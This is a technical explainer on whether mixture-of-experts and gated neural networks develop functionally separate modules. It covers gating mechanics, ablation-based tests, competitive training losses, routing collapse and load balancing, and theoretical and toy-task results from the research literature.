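# Emergent functional modularity in gated and mixture-of-experts networks

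## What functional modularity is and how a gated network works

A neural network is functionally modular when different parts of it do different jobs. The idea comes from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have argued for decades about whether the brain has separate systems for, say, recognising faces and parsing sentences. In machine learning the question comes up most naturally for mixture-of-experts (MoE) networks. These contain several parallel subnetworks, the experts, and a small learned function, the gate or router, that selects which experts process each input. Many large language models now have this design. Command A+, which the company Cohere released in 2026, has 128 experts and runs eight of them, plus one that is always on, for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*

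In an ordinary MoE, training adjusts the experts and the gate together to lower the error on the overall task, and nobody assigns experts to particular jobs such as arithmetic or Arabic. A division of labour may or may not appear. Even if it does, it may be too blurred for removing one part to eliminate only that part's function. A "module" here can be a single expert or a group of experts treated as one unit.

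People want such modules for practical reasons. If one group of experts handles code, an engineer can inspect that group when the model writes faulty code. A developer could remove a dangerous capability by deleting the experts that carry it. Modules could also save memory. An MoE has to keep all its experts loaded, including idle ones, so a user who needs only medical text would like to load only the medical experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give this selective loading as a main reason for their training method.

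### Inside a gated layer

Most current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers with two steps each. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces that single network with several, called experts. All of the experts can take the same input, the token's hidden state $x$, which is a list of numbers that encodes the token and its context.

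The gate multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix and gets one score $r_i$ for each expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Top-$k$ selection then keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights and drops the others, which the computer need not run at all. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the output of the layer is

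$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} p_i\, E_i(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} S_j(x)$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the $S_j$ are $n_s$ shared experts that run for every token whatever the gate computes. The network adds $y$ back to the vector that entered the layer and passes the sum on.

In a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, the gate might give the experts scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax weights are then 0.61, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 3 run. Real experts output long vectors, but in this example expert 1 outputs the single number 3, expert 3 outputs −1, and one shared expert outputs 0.5. The layer's output is 0.61 × 3 + 0.22 × (−1) + 0.5, or about 2.1.

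The two weights in this example add up to 0.83 because the softmax ran before the selection. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same order. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the sparse layer, selects the experts first and applies the softmax only to those selected. In this example, that order changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises the output to about 2.4. Some models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert independently, as *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains. The difference between sparse and dense gates is larger. A dense softmax gate gives every expert some positive weight on every input, so the output is a smooth average over all of them. Under top-$k$, the active set changes abruptly from one region of the input space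 to the next. For this reason, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats the two as different ways of combining experts.

Shared experts can affect modularity by changing what the routed experts need to learn. Dai and colleagues reason that tokens routed to different experts often need some of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar. Without a shared expert, several routed experts would each learn their own copy. A shared expert is always active, so it can hold this common knowledge, and the routed experts can differ more.

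The layer's design also determines what it means to ablate, or disable, an expert. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, replace the expert's output with zero, which measures what that expert was contributing. In the example, ablating expert 1 this way would leave only expert 3 and the shared expert contributing. Salomone and colleagues instead set the expert's score to minus infinity before the selection, which measures how well the remaining experts can cover for it. In the example, expert 2 would then take expert 1's place.

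Backpropagation trains the experts and the gate together. The gate's weights multiply the experts' outputs, so changing a weight changes the final error, and training uses that gradient to adjust the gate. Designers usually add a load-balancing term because the gate otherwise tends to send nearly all inputs to a few experts.

### Structure is not function

The word "modular" covers two properties that need not go together, and Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, keep them apart. A network is structurally modular when its units fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure, $Q$, compares the connections inside groups with the number that random rewiring would put there. For two equal groups, each fully connected inside, with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between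 them,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

This is 0 when every cross-connection exists and approaches one half as they disappear. With a tenth of them present it is about 0.41.

A network is functionally modular when its groups perform distinct functions, which $Q$ does not measure. Béna and Goodman, for example, trained small networks with $Q$ above 0.4 in which the two halves barely specialised. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) make a related criticism of methods that find modules by clustering a network's units. Several computations may share a unit that only passes signals along, even though separate weights do the computing. They therefore define a module as the subset of weights responsible for a chosen task.

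An MoE layer is structurally modular before training begins, because its experts have no connections to one another. The function of each expert is not determined at that point.

For functional modularity, Béna and Goodman take four conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, as Shallice and Cooper refined them in 2011. A module should carry out a sub-function, one piece of a larger task. It should be domain-specific, responding to and operating on only certain types of input. It should be separately modifiable, so that damage to one module does not affect how another works. It should also be informationally encapsulated, with restricted access to information outside its own state.

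Records of a module's activity, and in an MoE the gate's choices, provide evidence about domain specificity. Lesions in brains and ablations in networks provide evidence about separate modifiability. Encapsulation looks weak in any Transformer, since an expert reads a hidden state that attention and all the earlier layers have already written to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features in Fodor's account, of which a system needs most to an appreciable degree, and describes encapsulation as more or less essential among them. An expert could therefore pass every ablation test and still not be a module in Fodor's sense. It would have what the encyclopedia calls functional dissociability, which means that damage to it has little or no effect on other systems.

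### Four claims about a module

Suppose a group of experts receives most of the tokens in mathematical text. It is tempting to call them "the math experts", and that phrase can stand for any of four claims:

- The gate selects the module for mathematical inputs.
- The module is necessary for mathematics: without it, performance on mathematics falls.
- The module is sufficient for mathematics: with it and little else, performance on mathematics survives.
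- The module is necessary for mathematics and not for other functions: without it, mathematics suffers and the rest of the model's abilities stay roughly where they were.

Only the last of these is causal separation.

Routing statistics are correlations between inputs and the experts a gate selects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with associations at the bottom, the effects of interventions in the middle, and counterfactuals about a single case at the top. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Routing statistics are on the bottom rung, so they cannot establish how much a model depends on the experts its gate selects. Engmann and colleagues tested this dependence in OLMoE, an open language model that runs eight of 64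 experts per token in each layer, by removing seven of the eight selected experts in one layer at a time. In the layers they tested among the first ten, the model could mostly do without those seven. The average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats, and a rise of that size makes the correct next token about 8 per cent less probable. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.43 nats.

Necessity and sufficiency are also separate properties, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either component is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so ablating them one at a time has no effect and may lead someone to conclude that neither matters. Trained networks contain arrangements like the second, in which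 a backup component takes over when the usual one fails. The backup tends to compensate only partially (about 70 per cent in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), so the effect of ablation is smaller than the component's normal contribution but not zero.

Someone who wants to run only part of a model needs that part to be sufficient for the task. Wang and colleagues test for sufficiency by keeping a quarter of the experts for a given subject and discarding the rest. Their model loses about one percentage point, while a standard MoE loses about ten. This test does not show whether the discarded experts could also have handled the subject, or whether other subjects need the same quarter.

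Showing that a module is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour also does little to establish that it is functionally separate. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that the full model is trivially both for every behaviour it has. Establishing separation requires measuring how ablating the module affects other functions, which takes an experiment with at least two modules and two tasks.

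In this invented example, two networks each have two modules, and both modules run on every input. In both networks, the gate gives module 1 a weight of 0.8 and module 2 a weight of 0.2 on task A, and the reverse on task B. The networks look identical from their gate weights alone. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after each ablation.

| Module removed | First network, task A | First network, task B | Second network, task A | Second network, task B |
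|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 40 | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Module 2 | 4 | 35 | 28 | 35 |

In the first network, the modules are separated because removing either one severely impairs one task and barely affects the other. In the second, each module is exactly as necessary for "its" task as before, but the modules are not separated because both tasks need both of them. The gate's weights could not have revealed this difference. A weight of 0.2 multiplies module 2's output on task A, but it doesn't show how large that output is or how heavily later layers rely on it.

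Selectivity measures this difference as the largest off-target drop divided by the on-target drop, so smaller values mean a more selective module. For module 1 it is 5/40, or 0.13, in the first network and 30/40, or 0.75, in the second. Experimenters have to choose a threshold for selectivity and defend it. In the bottom row for the first network, task B collapses and task A holds, which shows that task A isn't simply fragile enough to suffer from any damage. The top row alone couldn't show this. Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern across the two rows a double dissociation.

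Real models produce both kinds of row. When Salomone and colleagues masked a family of experts that Command A+ uses heavily for Arabic, the loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats. The largest rise in any other language was 0.43 nats, in English, which gives a ratio of 0.24. Masking the mathematics family cut accuracy by 0.16 on a mathematics test and by 0.11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That ratio is 0.69, but it is rough because the tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

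Even when removing each of two modules harms only its own task, both modules may do the same kind of work. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, and then searched for the weights that each addition needed. Without the weights for the first pair, accuracy was 2 per cent on that pair and 100 per cent on the second. Without the weights for the second pair, accuracy was 99 per cent on the first and 2 per cent on the second. Both modules do addition, so the network had learned the same skill twice, which the researchers count as a failure to reuse it.

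### How much the trainer tells the network

Modularity is emergent if nobody specified how the network should divide the work. This is a matter of degree, and can be graded by how much information about the modules' roles goes into training.

Training on the task loss alone is at the bottom. The trainer penalises wrong outputs and does nothing else to shape how work is divided among the experts. The task loss may use labels, such as "cat" for a photograph in a classification task, but these are not role labels, because they specify the answer the whole network should give and leave open which expert should produce it. A load-balancing term is not a role label either, since it affects how much work each expert gets and not what kind.

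One step up, the trainer supplies a weak grouping signal. Wang and colleagues use document boundaries for this. During training, the router must choose experts for all of a document's tokens from a common pool. The boundaries indicate that these tokens probably belong together, but not what the document is about or which experts should form the pool.

With partial role labels, the trainer ties some data to particular modules and lets training determine where the rest goes. For example, one might tag a small share of the documents as chemistry and steer those towards one chosen expert, while all the other text stays untagged. With full role labels, the trainer ties all the data to modules. Methods such as FlexOlmo and BTX, which Wang and colleagues use as a contrast, divide the training data into predefined domains like mathematics and code and assign experts to them. Finding separate modules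 in these models is unsurprising, because the trainer built in the division. According to Wang and colleagues, domain labels for a whole training corpus are also ambiguous and hard to get, and fixed domains make the model less flexible when a new domain comes along.

Modules can also receive information about their roles without labels. In some of Béna and Goodman's networks, each module receives only one of two images, so the wiring already assigns much of each module's role. Béna and Goodman find considerably more specialisation in these networks than in those where both modules receive both images.

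## How competition between experts can divide a task, and how it fails

If every expert receives the same input and nobody assigns roles, any division of labour must come from the training error. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) worked out how the choice of loss affects this division in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They were concerned with interference, which occurs when a single network learns several subtasks and the weight changes that help with one tend to harm its performance on another. Separate experts avoid this if each training case changes the weights of only one or a few of them. The gate must therefore assign each case to only a few experts, which the loss in earlier systems did not encourage.

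### Three losses

Take one training case with target $d$. Expert $i$ outputs $o_i$, and the gate gives it weight $p_i$. For outputs that are single numbers, the three losses that Jacobs and colleagues compare are

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big(d - \sum_i p_i o_i\Big)^2$$

$$E_{\text{sep}} = \sum_i p_i\,(d - o_i)^2$$

$$E_{\text{mix}} = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d - o_i)^2}$$

The blended loss averages the experts' outputs and then measures the error of that average. The separate loss measures each expert's error and averages the errors. The mixture loss turns each expert's error into a likelihood, which is near 1 for a small error and drops quickly towards 0 for a large one, and then takes the negative logarithm of the average likelihood.

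Gradient descent moves each output against the derivative of the loss, so the derivatives determine which expert learns from the case:

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{blend}}}{\partial o_i} = -2p_i\Big(d - \sum_j p_j o_j\Big)$$

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{sep}}}{\partial o_i} = -2p_i\,(d - o_i)$$

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{mix}}}{\partial o_i} = -h_i\,(d - o_i), \qquad h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d - o_i)^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d - o_j)^2}}$$

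In the last derivative, differentiating the logarithm puts the sum in the denominator, and differentiating the exponential brings down the factor $d - o_i$. If the gate picks one expert at random, with probabilities $p_i$, and the target is that expert's output plus Gaussian noise, then the fraction $h_i$ is the posterior probability that the gate picked expert $i$, given the target.

Suppose the target is 4, one expert outputs 3, the other outputs 0, and the gate gives each a weight of one half. The gradients have these sizes:

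| Loss | Expert that outputs 3 | Expert that outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Separate | 1 | 4 |
| Mixture | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Under the blended loss, the average output is 1.5 and the remaining error is 2.5. Both experts receive equal shares of this error, even though one of them is nearly right. The loss can also make a good expert worse. If the outputs were 3 and 7, the average would be 5, and training would push both down, moving the 3 further from the target of 4. Hinton uses this kind of case in his lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts* to explain why averaging makes each expert compensate for the others' errors.

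The separate loss removes that problem, because the sign of an expert's gradient depends only on its own error. But the expert that is furthest off still learns most from the case, and only the gate counteracts this. The derivative with respect to expert $i$'s gate score is $p_i[(d - o_i)^2 - E_{\text{sep}}]$, so descent raises the score of any expert whose squared error is below the weighted average. In this example, the average is 8.5 and the derivatives are −3.75 and +3.75. The blended loss gives the gate the same derivatives here, so the two losses differ only in the gradients they give the experts.

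With the mixture loss, the better expert gets nearly all of the learning straight away. The likelihoods are 0.607 and 0.0003, so $h_i$ is 0.9994 for the better expert and 0.0006 for the other. The gate's weights also move towards these values. The experts compete because the $h_i$ add up to one, so a larger share for one expert leaves less for the rest.

The competition is strongest while errors are large. If the outputs were 3.9 and 3.5, the gradients would be about 0.05 and 0.23, so the worse expert would again learn more. Whether an error is large depends on the width of the Gaussian, which is 1 in these formulas.

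Current mixture-of-experts language models add up the weighted outputs of the selected experts within each layer, as in the blended loss, rather than using the mixture loss. Competition comes from top-$k$ selection, because experts that the gate doesn't select for a token get no gradient from that token. The selected experts still share a residual error and can compensate for one another, which is one reason to expect the functional unit to be a group of experts that often run together rather than a single expert.

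### What the early experiments found

Jacobs and colleagues tested the mixture loss on the four vowels in "heed", "hid", "hod" and "had". Their data were the first two formants (resonant frequencies of the vocal tract) from recordings of 75 speakers, 50 for training and 25 for testing. The vowels form two pairs, and the formant values overlap within each pair. Each expert could draw only one straight decision line, so no expert could separate all four vowels alone. They compared mixtures of four and eight such experts with ordinary networks of about the same size. They trained each model 25 times, stopping each run when it reached a fixed training error.

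| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 90 | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 90 | 1,083 |
| Single network, 6 hidden units | 90 | 2,209 |
| Single network, 12 hidden units | 90 | 2,435 |

The mixtures were no more accurate, but they learned in about half the time. At first the gate weighted all experts equally, and every expert's decision line moved towards the same compromise position, the best one for an expert that has to handle all four vowels. Then one expert happened to receive slightly more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and the lines separated. In the run shown in the paper, one expert ended up handling "heed" and "hid" while two others shared "hod" and "had", each covering part of a slightly curved boundary. By the end of every run, the gate gave effectively zero weight to all but two or three experts.

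Nobody had told the network about the two pairs, so this is a small but clear case of emergent specialisation. The researchers did not remove any expert to see which vowels the network would then misclassify. An unreviewed replication, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, reproduced the split between the pairs with a slightly different kind of expert, but not the doubled learning speed.

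In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan gave the gate an easier problem. Their network saw one of nine objects at one of nine places on a simulated retina and had to report either the object (the "what" task) or its place (the "where" task). Jacobs, Jordan and Barto had already tried an earlier version of the architecture on the same two tasks. The network had three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. The "where" task is linearly separable, meaning that a network with no hidden layer can solve it. The most economical arrangement therefore gives "where" to the expert with no hidden units and "what" to one of the others, and training produced this arrangement every time.

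The result is good evidence that an expert's structure can determine which task it acquires. *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture* also found that networks tend to learn the tasks that suit their structure. The "what and where" result is weaker evidence that a gate can discover what the tasks are, because the gate received only a signal naming the current task. Although that signal is not a role label, it has only two values, so the gate can divide the work in at most two ways. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton found on a harder vowel task that the gate's input strongly influences how the work is divided.

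The gate had more to learn in Jacobs and Jordan's other experiment, in which a simulated robot arm had to move payloads of different masses along a set path. The gate received each payload's identity but not its mass. With six experts available, the mixture learned to group payloads of similar mass, using different experts for light, medium and heavy ones. It also learned faster than a single network.

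### Routing collapse and load balancing

The feedback that separates experts can also leave most of them untrained. Suppose that two experts both output 2 when the target is 4, and that the gate weights them 0.6 and 0.4. Under the separate loss, their gradients have magnitudes 2.4 and 1.6. After a step of size 0.1 they output 2.24 and 2.16, so the expert with the larger weight is now also more accurate, and the next update increases its weight. Top-$k$ selection strengthens this effect, because an expert outside the top $k$ gets no gradient and so cannot catch up.

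The same loop produces specialisation when different experts do best on different inputs, as happened with the vowels, and routing collapse when one expert does best on nearly all of them. An idle expert can be harmless, since a task with two parts may need only two experts. In a large model, though, collapse wastes most of the parameters and leaves the task almost undivided.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss. In a common form, with $n$ experts,

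$$L_{\text{bal}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the gate sends to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that it gives that expert. Counting tokens has no useful gradient, so training acts through $P_i$, and it lowers the probability of an expert most when $f_i$ is high. With four experts in even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is a quarter, and the loss is $4 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 1$. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the loss is 4.

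A gate that picks experts at random also scores 1. The loss doesn't depend on which tokens went to which expert, so an even load is no evidence of specialisation. Mutual information measures specialisation as how much knowing the expert reveals about the kind of input, in nats. The table gives the loss and the mutual information for invented cases with four kinds of text and four experts, assuming that the gate's average probability for each expert matches the share of tokens it sends there.

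| Kinds of text | How the gate assigns them | Balancing loss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | Each kind to its own expert | 1 | 1.39 |
| Equally common | At random | 1 | 0 |
| Equally common | Everything to one expert | 4 | 0 |
| 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent | Each kind to its own expert | 2.08 | 0.94 |
| 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent | Common kind spread out until the load is even | 1 | 0.44 |

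The last two rows show balancing reducing specialisation. When one kind of text makes up 70 per cent of the data, a perfect division is unbalanced and incurs a penalty. Evening out the load sends most of the common text to the other three experts, where it makes up 60 per cent of each one's input, and the mutual information falls by more than half. The balancing loss normally has a small coefficient, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty, but a modest gain may not.

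The same conflict arises when the trainer balances the load over a small batch. If the batch is a single chemistry article, an even load requires every expert to process chemistry, whereas balancing over many documents allows a group of experts to specialize in it. Balancing causes a different problem when there are more experts than kinds of input. It spreads each kind over several experts, which keeps the kinds separate but can make the experts for one kind interchangeable, so ablating them one at a time may understate their importance.

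### When the data favour a division

Balancing keeps the experts in use but doesn't give them different things to learn. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked what makes experts with the same architecture and training diverge. They built a classification problem in which dividing the work among experts helps. Each input is a shuffled set of patches, like pieces of a cut-up image, and belongs to one of $K$ clusters. One patch marks the cluster. Another holds a clue, a direction specific to that cluster, whose sign gives the label, +1 or −1. A third holds a decoy, the clue direction of some other cluster with a random sign. The remaining patches are noise. The marker and clue directions are all at right angles to each other.

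A network that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores cannot solve this. Chen and colleagues prove that if clues and decoys are equally strong, its error rate is at least one eighth, however wide it is. A short argument gives the same figure. Suppose an input contains cluster A's clue with a plus sign and cluster B's with a minus sign. The label is +1 if the marker is A's and −1 if it is B's. Only the marker differs, so marker A must have a higher score than marker B for the network to get both inputs right. Reversing both signs reverses the labels, so marker B must then have the higher score. The two requirements conflict, so the network gets at least one of these four inputs wrong. Clue and decoy disagree in half of all inputs, so the error rate is at least a quarter of a half, or one eighth.

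This class includes every two-layer convolutional network of the type the paper uses as an expert, and any simple sum of such networks. It excludes deeper networks that combine patches before scoring them, so the theorem leaves open whether an MoE would outperform all single networks.

A gated mixture of the same small networks solves the problem almost perfectly, given enough experts and data. Chen and colleagues prove this for a gate that starts at zero, adds random noise to its scores, and sends each input to one expert. The noise makes the early choices nearly uniform, so every expert trains on every cluster for a while. By chance, each expert's initial weights align slightly better with one cluster's clue than with the others, and training enlarges that difference. The experts end up in $K$ groups, each accurate on its own cluster, and the gate then learns to use the marker to send inputs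 to the right group.

The enlargement depends on nonlinear experts. The experts in the proof cube their inputs, so a filter with alignment $a$ to a clue contributes in proportion to $a^3$, with gradient $3a^2$. Initial alignments of 0.2 and 0.1 give gradients of 0.12 and 0.03, so the larger one grows four times as fast. In a linear expert, both gradients would be 1 and the initial difference would soon be negligible. The proof also relies on normalising the experts' gradients, which lets experts in the same group train at the same speed even if the gate uses them unequally. This removes the feedback loop that causes collapse, so the theorem does not show that gradient descent without normalisation would avoid collapse.

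Chen and colleagues ran the comparison with eight experts on 16,000 synthetic training examples in four clusters. They measured the division by dispatch entropy, which is 0 if each expert receives examples from only one cluster and reaches its maximum of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) if each expert receives an even mix of all four.

| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|
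| Single linear network | 68.7 | n/a |
| Single nonlinear network | 79.5 | n/a |
| Mixture of linear experts | 93.0 | 1.30 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.5 | 0.10 |

The mixture of linear experts could represent the correct solution, and it reached 93 per cent accuracy, but its gate learned almost none of the cluster structure. A mixture can therefore clearly outperform a single network without dividing the task into its natural parts.

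In one run with perfect accuracy, four experts received one cluster each and the other four received nothing. If the gate's probabilities matched its choices, this ideal division would score 2 on the balancing loss, twice the score of random assignment. On real images, the benefit depended on the task. Mixtures did no better than single networks at classifying the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the task was to detect whether a photograph had been rotated by 30 degrees, so that the categories could act as hidden clusters, a mixture raised accuracy from 88.2 to 92.6 per cent with one common architecture. These accuracy figures do not show whether the experts had divided the images by category.

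Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extend the theory to regression, where the network predicts a number. In their model, each cluster has its own function, and all clusters share another, which enters with different strengths that add up to zero. With two clusters, for example, the shared function could be added to the answer in one and subtracted in the other. When a single network trains on all the clusters together, its gradients for the shared function nearly cancel. For an example of this kind, they prove that no neuron in a single two-layer network ever aligns with the shared function more than expected by chance. A mixture learns both kinds of function because the gradients no longer cancel once the gate has separated the clusters.

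In their proof, the experts have to make some progress before the gate can learn, because the gate learns only from differences in how well the experts do on each cluster. This exploration stage takes on the order of $d^{k-1}$ samples in $d$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The information exponent $k$ is the degree of the lowest term in the target function's Hermite polynomial expansion, and the theorem assumes it is above 2. In a simulation with 200 dimensions, two clusters and eight experts, Kawata and colleagues trained the experts for 3.5 million steps, then trained the gate for 300.

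The training procedure is less natural than in Chen and colleagues' version. It trains the experts and the gate in separate phases, resets the experts' weights after the gate has learned, and switches to a different routing rule halfway through. The theorem shows that gradient training can find the clusters under this schedule, but not that the experts and gate would find them when trained together, as they are in a language model.

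In both proofs, random initial differences determine which expert gets which cluster. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) isolates this effect in a linear network with two hidden neurons, treating each neuron as a separate pathway. Both pathways learn the same task at the same time, so progress in one changes the error left for the other.

### The pull towards shared solutions

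The proofs so far concern tasks whose parts conflict. When the parts have something in common, gradient descent tends towards a shared solution. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse this in gated deep linear networks, where every layer is linear but gates switch units and connections on or off for each input. The gates make the network nonlinear, but the learning equations stay simple enough to solve in some cases. They specify the gates in advance as part of the data, so their theory describes how the weights change during training under a given gating pattern, but not how the gating is learned.

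In these networks, a weight's gradient is a sum over all the active paths through it. A path learns faster if its inputs and outputs are strongly correlated. Other things being equal, a weight learns faster if it belongs to more paths, so shared weights have an advantage in what Saxe and colleagues describe as a race between pathways.

Their main example has $M$ sources of input and $M$ destinations for output, with the same mapping to learn on every route. Each source and each destination has its own weights, and one hidden layer lies on every route. Training covers $K$ destinations for each source. A source's own weights therefore take part in $K$ trained routes, while the hidden layer takes part in all $KM$ of them. If $B_1$ is the strength of the source and destination weights for one component of the mapping, and $B_2$ is the strength of the hidden weights, then

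$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{M}B_2B_1\,(S - B_2B_1^2D), \qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = B_1^2\,(S - B_2B_1^2D)$$

where $S$ measures the correlation between input and output, $D$ measures the variation in the input, and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. These equations keep $MB_1^2 - B_2^2$ constant. If all weights start near zero, the constant is near zero too, and $B_2$ stays close to $\sqrt{M}$ times $B_1$. In the simulation $M$ was 7 and $K$ was 4, so the hidden weights grew about 2.6 times as large as the others. The network came to represent an item in the same way whichever source it arrived from, and it gave the right answers on the 21 routes out of 49 that training had never covered.

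This tendency to share works against separate modules, but sharing was clearly the better solution here because all the routes needed the same mapping, and separate modules would each have had to learn it from less data. In Kawata and colleagues' problem, the clusters need opposite signs of the same function, so pooling them destroys the signal. Text contains both situations, since chemistry and law use the same grammar but give some words different meanings. Gradient descent will therefore probably produce partly shared experts, even when separate experts would handle some of the content better.

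*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examines what this means for networks that already have separate modules. Its datasets can be solved in two ways. One dataset has eight objects, each with three binary features, such as size, shape and colour, and its own identifier. If a network learns the part of the answer that depends on the features from those features alone, four random examples are enough 91 per cent of the time, whereas a network that relies on identifiers has to see all eight objects.

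Jarvis and colleagues derive exactly how linear networks learn every dataset in this family. Networks without modules never learn the solution that uses only the features, even though they could represent it, because gradient descent mixes in the identifiers. Modular networks can learn it, but only if the boundaries between modules separate the features perfectly from everything else. The researchers drew those boundaries themselves, whereas a gate trained only on task error would have to find them. Jarvis and colleagues report that the results also hold in a more realistic case, convolutional networks that label handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

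## Toy tasks with a known division of labour

Tasks on real data rarely have a single correct division, so it is hard to judge whether a network has divided one correctly. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner, 2023) reports that the original mixture-of-experts training can fail badly to find an intuitive division even on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but it isn't obvious how a few experts should divide ten digits. In a toy task, the experimenter builds the task from known parts and can check whether the modules match them. The parts in Chen and colleagues' task were four clusters, which nonlinear experts separated almost perfectly, though most other toy results are less encouraging.

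### Two digits and one bit

Béna and Goodman showed small networks two handwritten digits, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and trained them to report one of the two. Parity determines which one:

$$T = \sigma D_1 + (1-\sigma)\,D_2, \qquad \sigma = (D_1 + D_2) \bmod 2$$

If one digit is odd and the other even, $\sigma$ is 1 and the answer is $D_1$. Otherwise the answer is $D_2$. A 0 and a 3 therefore give 0, and a 4 and an 8 give 8. (The paper's worked example has the two cases the other way round, but the networks learn both versions together, so nothing depends on this.)

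Each network has two modules. In the modular solution, each module recognises one digit and sends the other module a single bit, the parity of its own digit. The network could solve the task just as well if both modules recognised both digits, or if they sent each other everything they had computed.

The modules are recurrent, which means that their neurons pass signals to one another over several time steps, here between two and five. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons and all of its internal connections. A fraction $p$ of the 625 possible connections runs in each direction between the modules. The first section's formula for the structural score $Q$ follows from a short calculation. With $n$ neurons per module, there are $2n^2$ internal connections and $2pn^2$ cross-connections, so a share $1/(1+p)$ of the total is internal. Random rewiring would make half of them internal,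 and $Q$ is the difference:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

| Fraction $p$ | Connections each way | Internal share (%) | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 91 | 0.409 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 99 | 0.490 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 99.8 | 0.498 |

Going from 62 connections to one raises $Q$ by only 0.09, so a network can have a high $Q$ and still allow a lot of communication.

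Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, each giving a score $M(m,k)$ for how strongly module $m$ is linked to digit $k$.

- In probing, they freeze the trained network and train a new one to read digit $k$ from the state of module $m$ alone. The score is the new network's accuracy.
- In ablation, they train one readout on the states of both modules, mask one module, and record how much the readout's accuracy on digit $k$ falls.
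- In the correlation measure, they hold digit $k$ fixed, vary the other digit, and record how similar the states of module $m$ remain.

They then rescale each score by its base value $b$, such as the 10 per cent accuracy of guessing among ten digits, and combine the scores:

$$\bar M(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b}, \qquad F^m = \bar M(m,1) - \bar M(m,2), \qquad F = \frac{|F^1 - F^2|}{2}$$

If a probe on module 1 reads the first digit with 91 per cent accuracy and the second with 28 per cent, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and $F^1$ is 0.7. If module 2 has the same scores with the digits swapped, $F$ is also 0.7. If both modules score higher on the first digit by the same margin, $F$ is 0, because they do not divide the task.

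Probing can overstate what a module has learned. Béna and Goodman (2021) describe this problem in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the study. A retrained readout could recognise the digits very well even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, because a module's state still contains most of the image. They therefore placed a bottleneck of five neurons between the module and the readout, wide enough for a digit's identity but too narrow for the whole image. The ablation measure locates the information about each digit, but because it uses a new readout, it doesn't directly test how much the network's own answers depend on the module.

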